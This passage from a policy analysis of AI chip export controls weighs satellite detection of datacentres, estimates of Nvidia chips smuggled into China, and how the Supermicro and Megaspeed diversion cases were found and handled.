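No single sign is reliable for every site. New Carlisle, the largest in the November ranking, has no cooling equipment outside its buildings, so Epoch AI used regulatory filings and other reporting as well as images. According to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, Colossus 2 takes no power from the public grid, so the local utility's records would not reveal its consumption. But the gas turbines that power it, just across the state line in Mississippi, are plainly visible in satellite images.

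Not every country has public permit databases like the American ones, but outsiders have followed the Horinger site closely. Epoch AI's timeline begins in October 2023, when builders cleared the land after an official ceremony. Epoch AI followed later stages by looking at paving, cranes and parked cars. It judged that a building was in operation when the cooling fans left coloured streaks in an image, a sign that the blades were turning. A local government notice in September 2026 gave the completion date of another building. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

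By early December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power (with a 90% range of 30% to 79%), up from about 15% a year earlier. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI prioritizes large sites that opened in 2024 or later and says that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find and could add up to a lot of computing power.

### Ten megawatts and below

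Satellites seem able to reliably detect sites down to about a hundredth of the size of New Carlisle. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments might enforce an international agreement on AI, puts the limit at about 10 megawatts, which it equates with 10,000 H100e. This estimate is based mainly on Joshua Clymer's classifier for finding datacentres in satellite images. The classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

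The threshold rests on only four missed sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it comes from a single analysis, but they also give a physical explanation for it. Cooling towers are economical only above roughly 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100s needs such towers but fits into about 2,000 square metres, so it stands out, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Satellites are most useful as a first filter to narrow down which buildings investigators have to check by other means.

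The limit is on power and heat, so the computing power that fits under it grows with each generation of chips. Ten megawatts can power 2,300 to 4,000 Rubin chips, depending on whether one uses Supermicro's or Nvidia's figures, and these provide 20,000 to 35,000 H100e. A developer would need 34 to 60 sites of 10 megawatts each to assemble the 1.2 million H100e in the worked example, as well as a way to train across them.

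Investigators can also search electricity records. An AI datacentre draws a large, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But many other customers have the same pattern, including smelters, chemical plants, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of over 10 gigawatts. A utility's records would show a 10-megawatt load but not its purpose, and foreign investigators would need the utility to share the records. An owner who generates power on site avoids these records.

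### Sites that someone is trying to hide

Those thresholds assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out, though they consider 100,000 difficult to hide. To get a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, they counted the chips that nobody has traced. Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million were attributable to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expected that further work could trace many of these, and that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

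A million chips is as many as Amodei's first premise requires, so the public record of who owns AI chips has a gap large enough for a frontier cluster. But the comparison is weak, because the figure is a judgement about how many chips further research would trace, and those chips probably belong to many owners. It also doesn't measure smuggling, since an untraced chip may be in a legal datacentre and a dealer may have resold a traced one.

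The sea is one of the more exotic hiding places that researchers have considered. Teague and colleagues looked at whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100e under water. They assumed 150 to 200 megawatts, spread over 75 to 100 sealed steel pods on the seabed. Heat would not necessarily give the site away. For a cluster 100 metres wide whose heat mixes into the top 10 metres of water, they calculated the slowest current that would keep the warming below 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation:

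200 MW ÷ (4 million joules per cubic metre per °C × 0.3°C × 100 m × 10 m) ≈ 0.17 metres per second.

Currents along open coasts are usually well above this. Listening devices would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres, and the transformers' hum would sound much like a wind farm or a pumping station.

Building and maintaining the site would be harder to conceal. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables of the necessary size, and satellites can track them. A sealed pod also rules out the manual repairs that a large training run needs. Microsoft's largest underwater trial, with 864 servers, had few failures in two years, but those servers had no graphics processors. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to use a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building on land, where deliveries and staff attract little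 attention. They did not examine a gigawatt site, which would need about 500 pods of the size they assumed.

### What a satellite image leaves open

All these methods estimate a building's capacity, but they are much worse at identifying the chips inside, which satellites cannot see. When Epoch AI has no direct information, it infers the type of chip from the site's owner and opening date, using estimates of what that company has bought. This works for Google or Microsoft, whose purchases are fairly well known, but not for smuggled chips, because the buyer tries to hide the purchase.

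Assuming the wrong type of chip could cause a large error in an estimate of a site's computing power. Epoch AI's estimate of 81,000 H100e for Horinger sensibly assumes that Huawei filled the buildings with its own Ascend chips, and that about three-quarters of the rack space is in use. A site with the same 170 megawatts of IT power but Blackwell Ultra chips would have about 205,000 H100e, and its cooling towers could look the same.

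It is also hard to tell from overhead images who owns or uses a datacentre. Epoch AI says it sometimes does not know who uses one even after a thorough analysis, because cloud companies keep many rental contracts secret. Chinese companies rent DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, the largest site outside the United States in Epoch AI's November list.

Premise 2 concerns whether the American authorities would notice someone acquiring the chips. Satellite images help most with this early in a site's construction. Epoch AI found in 2025 that large sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of total power. Servers are installed near the end; at Horinger, Epoch AI assumes it takes three months to fill a completed building with machines. If American officials saw an unusually large site being built in China, they would therefore have a year or more to ask where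 its chips would come from and to watch the companies that might supply them.

They would have to find the answer outside China, because the owner doesn't need to hide the site from the Chinese authorities, who have no duty to help. The owner can also say the building is for Huawei's chips, and nothing in a satellite image would contradict that.

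## How many chips have been smuggled into China

Premise 2 is that a buyer cannot acquire chips on a very large scale without the American authorities noticing. If that is true, the amount already smuggled into China should be fairly small. No official count exists to check this against. CNAS found in 2025 that BIS, Nvidia and the other exporters all lacked a clear understanding of the smuggling. Three groups have estimated its size from court documents and press reports.

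The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI in April 2026, is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. Epoch AI based its estimate of smuggled chips on two separate calculations, one of the chips that had left the legal supply chain outside China and one of the chips that dealers were selling inside China. Since nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages, the two results should be similar.

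### From known cases to a total

For the first estimate, Epoch AI listed twelve alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro case accounts for half of that computing power, and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, accounts for almost two-fifths. The other ten cases total about 30,000 H100e, and the smallest involves a college student with six A100s. Epoch AI gives the manufacturer's price for six of the cases, which total $4.8 billion for 274,000 H100e, or about $17,600 per H100e.

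Courts have yet to rule on most of these allegations, and some of the chips may not have ended up in China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers reached China, along with between none and all of the 50,000 chips that seemed to be missing from Megaspeed's datacentres. It then reduces the total by about another fifth, because reports can be wrong. Finally, it divides the result by the detection rate, the share of all diverted computing power that has come to light. Its median estimate of that rate is about 25%.

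With the midpoint of each range, the sum looks like this:

(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e.

The three numbers in brackets are for Supermicro, Megaspeed and everyone else. Epoch AI instead used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The low end is below the 282,000 in the list because many of those chips may never have reached China.

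Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. In the calculation above, a rate of 80% gives 190,000 H100e and a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million, a span that covers nearly the whole range of the simulation. Nobody has measured the rate for AI chips. Epoch AI relied partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It thought the rate for chips should be higher than for some other illicit trades, because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can often reconstruct the earlier shipments.

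Using a single detection rate for cases of every size is also questionable. A scheme worth billions of dollars seems much more likely to become public than the sale of six chips. If prosecutors and journalists have already found most of the very large schemes, dividing by 25% gives too high a total, because two such schemes make up nine-tenths of the list's total. But officials may know of others that the public does not. For example, BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to one customer long before the indictment became public.

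Dividing by the detection rate also magnifies any mistake in the list, because each H100e that Epoch AI accepts as an alleged diversion adds about 3.2 H100e to the total. This matters for Megaspeed, where the evidence has changed. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, though it has not said how many it found there. Without Megaspeed, the sum above falls from 610,000 to about 435,000 H100e.

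### Counting dealers in China

The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI took this method from the 2025 CNAS paper by Grunewald and Tim Fist.

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors offering banned chips online and spoke to 25 of them. CNAS found about as many in its own searches of three Chinese websites. Some of these distributors might have had no chips to sell, and there might have been others that didn't advertise, so CNAS assumed that the true number was between 38 and 150. It also assumed that they sold an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month each. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 distributors and 1,600 chips a year each, which multiply to 120,000 chips a year. CNAS's full simulation gave a median estimate of around 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024.

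CNAS also modelled a second route, in which between one and ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send 40% to 99% of them on to China. It gave this only a 20% chance of having been a major route in 2024, because nearly all the press reports were about small dealers. The largest cases made public since then involve bulk orders, so that estimate may be too low. However, CNAS thought it had probably underestimated the difficulties of smuggling, because it had modelled only the ways smuggling could succeed.

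As a rough check, CNAS looked at what the dealers claimed to have in stock and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated a quantity, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400. At those averages, the listings would total about 100,000 chips. Some are probably fake, and several dealers may be advertising the same chips, but the largest sales are unlikely to appear on a public website.

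Epoch AI kept the CNAS ranges for 2024 and widened the number of dealers to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting. It also allowed for much larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the American restriction on the H20 led buyers to turn to smuggled chips. The Financial Times had reported that smugglers brought in over $1 billion worth of chips in those months, and that one dealer sold almost $400 million worth. Epoch AI assumed that journalists could find the dealers who handle about 82% of smuggled chips, and scaled the result up to cover the rest. Its median estimate for the two years was 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

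Epoch AI combined the two estimates by taking a weighted average of random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate because indictments give specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, which is above the midpoint of the two medians (615,000) even though the diversion estimate has the lower median. This is because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging the draws pulls the median up towards the mean.

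Averaging also narrows the range, because a high draw from one estimate is often averaged with a low draw from the other. The combined range starts at 290,000 H100e, although the separate ranges start at 180,000 and 230,000. This narrowing depends on the two estimates being independent, but five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in Epoch AI's evidence on dealers. The published range is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

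### Three estimates from much the same evidence

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a lower total of 452,000 H100e. The table compares the three estimates in H100e, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | none | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
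| Both years | none | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

CNAS counted chips, and Epoch AI converted that count to 103,000 H100e to allow for the older A100s among them. ChinaTalk treated all 140,000 of its chips as equal to H100s. Epoch AI's totals are higher partly because it assumes newer chips. It thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which the Financial Times had described as the most popular and most widely available on the black market. The difference is smaller in numbers of chips, at 466,000 for Epoch AI and 378,000 for CNAS and ChinaTalk combined.

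The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI borrowed its dealer model from CNAS, ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and ran a similar simulation for 2025, and all three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. New information can also change the estimates substantially. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30% from 240,000 H100e.

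ChinaTalk estimated that all the computing power available to China, including rented chips abroad, came to about 2.8 million H100e. As an independent check, a colleague worked backwards from the needs of Chinese AI models and got nearly the same number. But smuggled chips are only about a sixth of that total, and ChinaTalk's range for rented chips alone runs from 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. The check could easily miss an error of several hundred thousand H100e in the smuggling figure.

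Earlier forecasts were much too low if any of these estimates is close. In October 2023 the CNAS researchers forecast a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would reach China in 2024 if there was a concerted smuggling effort. The CNAS paper's later median for that year is eleven times that number.

### What customs records add

Trade statistics can provide evidence of smuggling that journalists and prosecutors have not uncovered. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

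Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap quite well. An exporter has a strong reason to mislabel AI servers when they leave Malaysia, but much less reason to do so when they arrive in China, where owning and selling them is legal. Such gaps can also have innocent causes. Countries sometimes classify the same goods differently, and a server that travels through Hong Kong may count as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's records and an import from Malaysia in China's. Juniewicz describes the data only as consistent with smuggling.

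If the whole gap consisted of smuggled AI servers at $17,600 per H100e, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e, or a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. That is a lot for one route, and it excludes any servers that the importer also declared as something else in China. A total in the low tens of thousands is therefore hard to believe, but we can't tell from the gap whether the total is 300,000 or a million.

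Malaysia imports enough chips to supply a trade of this size. TrendForce (2025) reported that the country imported $5.33 billion of graphics processors between February and April 2025, about an eighth of Nvidia's expected revenue for the quarter. Those three months of imports were worth more than the two-year gap, though many of the chips presumably went into Malaysian datacentres. Nvidia reports sales by the customer's billing address, so its accounts don't show where the chips are.

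### Shipments that researchers can document

Researchers who look for individual shipments find far fewer chips. C4ADS searched trade data and identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, or roughly the price of one server with eight chips. At the manufacturer's prices in Epoch AI's table, the chips in the median estimate would be worth almost 900 times as much as all 50 shipments.

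The two figures are compatible because C4ADS counted a chip only if the documents named it. According to CNAS, dealers told reporters that they relabel their shipments as tea or toys, which a search for Nvidia products would miss. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow. The findings do show that restricted chips have crossed several borders under their real names without anyone stopping them, which suggests that customs officers were not checking shipments closely.

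### More than $10 billion of chips

Epoch AI does not put a dollar value on its total, but the prices of the known cases allow a rough calculation:

660,000 H100e × $17,600 ≈ $11.6 billion.

In dollars, the 90% range is $5 billion to $28 billion. This assumes that the unknown chips cost about as much as the known ones. H100s in the table cost around $25,000 each, while the chips in the two largest cases, which include many Blackwells, cost about $16,700 per H100e. Using the first price for 2024 and the second for 2025 gives $12 billion, so the mix of chips makes little difference. Buyers in China paid more than this. Epoch AI thinks dealers may charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which would bring the buyers' spending to between $17 billion and $23 billion.

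Amodei thought that $10 billion would be hard to hide. The median estimate is slightly above that, but it covers two years and many buyers and sellers. The estimate for 2025 alone is about $8.4 billion. The largest scheme in Epoch AI's list involved $2.5 billion and was eventually discovered. So the estimate does not show that a single buyer can hide a $10 billion purchase.

More recently, according to Grunewald, two people told The Information that a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, worth at least $7.5 billion. It is unclear how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases. If their account is right, one network handled half as many chips as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smugglers combined. That wouldn't necessarily mean Epoch AI's total is too low, because its detection rate is meant to account for undiscovered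 cases.

Using Epoch AI's total to test premise 2 is somewhat circular. The diversion estimate assumes that about three-quarters of the smuggling has gone undetected, so it can't also be evidence that billions of dollars' worth of chips can go undetected. The dealer estimate is better evidence because it doesn't use a detection rate. Its median is worth about $12 billion, compared with less than $5 billion for all twelve known cases, even if every allegation is true. The Malaysian gap is weaker evidence, because $3.2 billion is less than the value of the known cases and may partly overlap with them.

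This makes premise 2 weaker than Amodei presented it. The authorities noticed a large smuggling trade, and newspapers were reporting on it by 2025. But the authorities do not seem to have traced most of the shipments, and roughly $10 billion worth of chips still arrived. At this scale, much therefore depends on premise 3, that the authorities will stop a trade once they notice it. The trade is still far from Amodei's larger figure of $100 billion, which is more than three times the top of the range.

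### More than half of Colossus 2

Colossus 2, the American site with the most computing power in Epoch AI's November figures, has about 1.11 million H100e. The estimated 660,000 H100e smuggled into China is 59% of that, with a 90% range of 26% to 144%. The diversions in Epoch AI's list equal a quarter of the site's computing power.

This comparison somewhat understates the relative size of the smuggled total, because it compares chips that had arrived by the end of 2025 with a site as it stood almost a year later. Based on a doubling time of seven months, the record was about 370,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and the smuggled total was about 1.8 times as large. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) similarly equates more than 450,000 smuggled chips with one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026.

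Smugglers therefore probably brought more computing power into China over two years than the largest American site had at the end of that period. This is evidence against any version of premise 2 which says that a frontier cluster's worth of chips cannot get into China unnoticed or unstopped. It doesn't show whether one developer could collect that many. The New York Times heard of companies ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time, and the largest order that one vendor described was for 2,000.

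To match Colossus 2 in a single year, smugglers would have to bring 2.3 times as much computing power into China as Epoch AI estimates they did in 2025. About 126,000 Rubin chips would be enough, fewer than the estimated 280,000 chips of all kinds smuggled in 2025, but they would cost roughly $10 billion.

### Smuggling in 2026

All three estimates stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thought smuggling might have declined since then, because the United States had formally loosened its controls and investigators had broken up several large operations. It was unsure how many more chips the looser controls would let China buy legally. If smugglers kept up their 2025 pace, the total would reach about 1.1 million H100e by the end of 2026, roughly the computing power of Colossus 2 in November.

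The trade has evidently continued. In June 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, worth $12.9 million and bound for another Asian country, according to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*. In October Malaysia intercepted a second shipment of servers, which had been declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Each seizure was worth nearly as much as the 50 shipments that C4ADS documented over three years. But Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 works out to about $23 million worth of smuggled chips a day, so the two seizures together equal little more than one day's trade at that rate.

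## How the largest known diversions worked and how they were found

The two largest known cases of diversion are the best available test of premise 3, that the authorities stop the trade in time once they notice it. In one, prosecutors say a front company bought $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers and sent most of them to China. In the other, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and Nvidia at first located fewer than two-thirds of the chips.

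Most of these claims are still allegations. One defendant has pleaded guilty, but no jury has heard either case, and prosecutors have not charged Supermicro or Megaspeed.

### Supermicro's $2.5 billion customer

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarizes the first charges, which date from March 2026. Prosecutors accuse Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and outside broker Ting-Wei Sun of using a buyer in Southeast Asia as a front. The buyer, which prosecutors call Company-1, ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. False documents named it as the final user to get the orders through Supermicro's internal approval. Company-1 then had the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

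Prosecutors give a firm figure for only part of the $2.5 billion. They say at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. If that took three weeks, the flow was about $170 million a week. During those weeks, this one customer of one server maker seems to have matched the average weekly rate that Epoch AI's median estimate implies for the whole smuggling trade in 2025. At that pace, the full $2.5 billion would have taken about 15 weeks.

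It is less clear what happened to the other $2 billion. According to the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, Company-1 could not store or use so many servers, and most of them went to China. If so, the authorities or Supermicro could have kept back less than half of them.

Supermicro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025, about three months after the $510 million of shipments. Prosecutors say the auditors saw non-working replicas. The defendants had allegedly set up thousands of them where Company-1 claimed to keep its servers, after the real ones had left for China. Some of these replicas later stood in a warehouse that the Commerce Department was about to inspect, and surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing them. Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether the inspectors were fooled. Because the real servers had already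 left, the inspection could at most have established that they were gone.

BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 well before any of this became public. The arrests followed on 19 March 2026, according to the Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, *3 Men Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle U.S. AI to China* (2026).

The strongest evidence so far is Sun's guilty plea in October 2026. The plea makes it hard to doubt that some conspiracy existed, but it does not establish what the others did or how many servers reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and the Taiwan manager is a fugitive. Supermicro blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance process, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

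### Orders for a buyer that Supermicro had blocked

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the original. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) links the scheme to Megaspeed and names a new defendant, Shuwei Shao, a fugitive who runs a Chinese electronics company. Prosecutors say he paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, hid the real buyers behind his own companies and coordinated shipments to China. The alleged recipients include a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military, according to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026).

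The new indictment alleges that efforts to supply Megaspeed continued after Supermicro blocked it in February 2025. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), prosecutors say Liaw then asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company and told him that Megaspeed was the real buyer. At the usual eight chips per server, these would contain more than 8,000 chips. In July 2025, a month after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order 256 more servers, or about 2,000 chips.

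A request for an order does not prove delivery, so these numbers cannot simply be added to a smuggling total. But if the account is right, Supermicro's compliance staff correctly identified a risky customer early, and blocking it changed little except the name on the order form. The people accused of evading the block included one of the company's founders, which is presumably unusual, but splitting orders among front companies does not require an insider.

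### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed rents out computing power from datacentres in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 chips, worth about $1.7 billion, are the ones Epoch AI lists as missing. C4ADS found that Megaspeed has a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

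The missing chips may have been in a warehouse or on their way to a new site rather than smuggled, and Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in early December 2026 that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. Nvidia is now examining possible export control violations and has delayed its quarterly report, according to The Straits Times.

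Nvidia's statement and the December indictment can both be true. Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed's reported suppliers were Nvidia and the server maker Aivres. The new charges concern Supermicro servers ordered through other companies. Megaspeed could have kept every chip it bought in its own name while other buyers sent chips to China on its behalf, and an inventory of its datacentres would not reveal this.

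The largest figure for Megaspeed, 240,000 chips worth at least $7.5 billion, comes from The Information's two sources and is the least well supported. Even if all 50,000 missing chips were among them, the other 190,000, worth about $5.8 billion, would have to come from other buyers. That is consistent with the use of front companies, but prosecutors have not publicly alleged anything of that size. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls.

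### What officials did about Megaspeed

American officials noticed Megaspeed early. The Department of Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. Huang has since said that Megaspeed would not open some boxes, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*.

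After that, nearly a year and a half passed before the government took public action against the company. Accounts of this period conflict. The New York Times reported that Commerce had halted its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators and said a senior Commerce official had agreed to it. According to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), Commerce officials replied that senior staff had not told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the case. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause and says that Justice took the lead after the June check.

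The innocent explanation is plausible. Prosecutors often have good reason to keep a regulator from acting while they build a case, since a public measure would warn the suspects. But if the offence is continuing, a longer secret investigation means more time in which other sellers may not know that they should refuse the customer. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's public directory still listed Megaspeed as an official cloud partner as late as November 2026.

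BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about two weeks after new press reports. The research firm Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* refers to reports that Commerce had stalled the listing for months while the Treasury Secretary and others pressed for it. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule contains no finding that they had diverted anything.

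This standard of proof is deliberately low. BIS can list a company because of a risk, without waiting for a conviction. So it didn't need the December indictment to act, and could have considered a listing when its agents returned from Singapore in June 2025. The listing also does more than Nvidia's private ban, because it binds every other seller and BIS will presume against granting licences.

### Measuring the delay

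The table lists the dates for both cases. It starts with the first purchases because prosecutors have not published the date of the first shipment to China in either case.

| | Supermicro's Company-1 | Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| First purchases | 2024 | 2023 or later |
| First known suspicion or check | August 2025 at the latest | 2024 |
| First known on-site check by US officials | After the August 2025 audit | June 2025 |
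| Prominent press report | March 2026, with the charges | October 2025 |
| First public action by US officials | 19 March 2026 | 23 November 2026 |
| From suspicion or check to public action | About 7 months or more | 23 to 35 months |

In the Supermicro case, the arrests came 15 to 27 months after the first purchase, depending on when in 2024 the orders began. The earliest shipments to China with a published date were in late April 2025, almost 11 months before the arrests.

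The table shows delays before public action, but some less visible steps came sooner. The BIS hold probably cut off Company-1 before the arrests did, and Nvidia stopped its own sales to Megaspeed 17 months before the Entity List designation. The delay in stopping the flow was therefore shorter than the table shows, at least for orders in the companies' own names. It may not have been much shorter overall, given the alleged orders through Japan and through Shao's companies.

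Commerce became suspicious of Megaspeed within about two years of its founding, which fits Grunewald and Aird's forecast that BIS would probably notice large-scale smuggling fairly soon. The long delay came at the next step.

### Detecting a flow and intercepting it

Premises 2 and 3 have to be judged separately here, because a flow can be detected without being intercepted. Investigators can detect a flow even after it has ended, but to intercept it they have to learn of it in time to hold the goods. Epoch AI remarks that detection is easier. An investigation can fully succeed at detection, reconstructing every past shipment and identifying every conspirator, when all of the chips are already running in China.

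The amount that gets through depends on the size of the flow as well as the delay:

value delivered = weekly flow × weeks until someone stops it.

The diversion in the Supermicro case reached $170 million a week at its known peak. At that rate, it would take 59 weeks to reach Amodei's figure of $10 billion, about three years to reach the $26 billion of servers and networking in a gigawatt-class datacentre, and more than 11 years to reach $100 billion. If Company-1 had bought at the peak rate from its first order in 2024 until the arrests, it would have received between $11 billion and $20 billion of servers, instead of $2.5 billion.

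On these figures, the American authorities act fast enough to stop a single front company before it supplies $100 billion of chips, but probably not before it supplies $10 billion. The main limit on Company-1 may have been how many servers it could get Supermicro to sell it. Several such companies operating at once would reach these totals sooner, and the authorities would have to find each one.

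One argument in Amodei's favour is that a larger flow should attract attention sooner, and the Supermicro case gives this some support. Prosecutors say the scheme grew more brazen over time, and Supermicro was auditing Company-1 within about three months of the largest known shipments. Filling a gigawatt site in a year would mean ordering $500 million of servers a week. A customer that large would be one of the most important buyers in the industry, and suppliers would presumably ask to see its datacentres. But the suppliers in both cases did carry out checks, and in the case with the clearest evidence, the supplier's check allegedly came after the servers had gone.

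### Small resellers

Most of the known cases are far smaller. Of the ten smaller diversions on Epoch AI's list, eight involve fewer than 5,000 chips, and the largest involves about 10,000. In one of the few cases with an admission, a plea deal involving a company called Hao Global indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people over an alleged attempt to buy chips worth millions of dollars from a Californian hardware company and send them through Thailand, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.

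Dealers inside China are at the small end of the trade. In 2024, a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell banned chips, and many of the sellers the Wall Street Journal found sold only dozens of chips a month. Universities buy in even smaller lots. C4ADS found that the restricted chips in the procurement records it examined came bundled into multimillion-dollar contracts, through companies without the usual credentials.

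Small dealers are hard to suppress because there are many of them and new ones can replace those that close, but each sells relatively few chips. At the middle of the ranges CNAS assumed, a dealer sells about 1,600 chips a year, so 50 dealers would need a year to sell the roughly 80,000 chips that Epoch AI attributes to the Supermicro scheme. An investigator with limited time who wants to reduce China's computing power should therefore pursue the bulk buyers first.

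The two kinds of trade also overlap. The Financial Times found in 2025 that Supermicro servers were popular on the Chinese black market, including at the dealer that had sold almost $400 million of chips. Epoch AI says some of these may be the servers that later appeared in the indictment. If so, the front company was the dealers' wholesaler, and shutting down one large diversion would leave many small dealers short of stock, at least until they found another supplier.

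Large orders attract extra scrutiny even in this part of the market. The $120 million order for 2,400 chips that CNAS mentions was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check that the buyer had installed them. Epoch AI nevertheless lists it among the diversions that apparently went ahead. Oreskovic reported that Huang told senators diversion is hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happens at the level of its "customer's customer's customer". That may be true of the small dealers, but it is less true of Company-1, which allegedly bought directly from the server maker.

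### Whether Epoch AI counted the same chips twice

Epoch AI's April 2026 list treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases, with about 141,000 H100e for Supermicro and 111,000 for Megaspeed. Some chips could be counted in both figures because, according to the December indictment, Supermicro servers went to China on behalf of Megaspeed.

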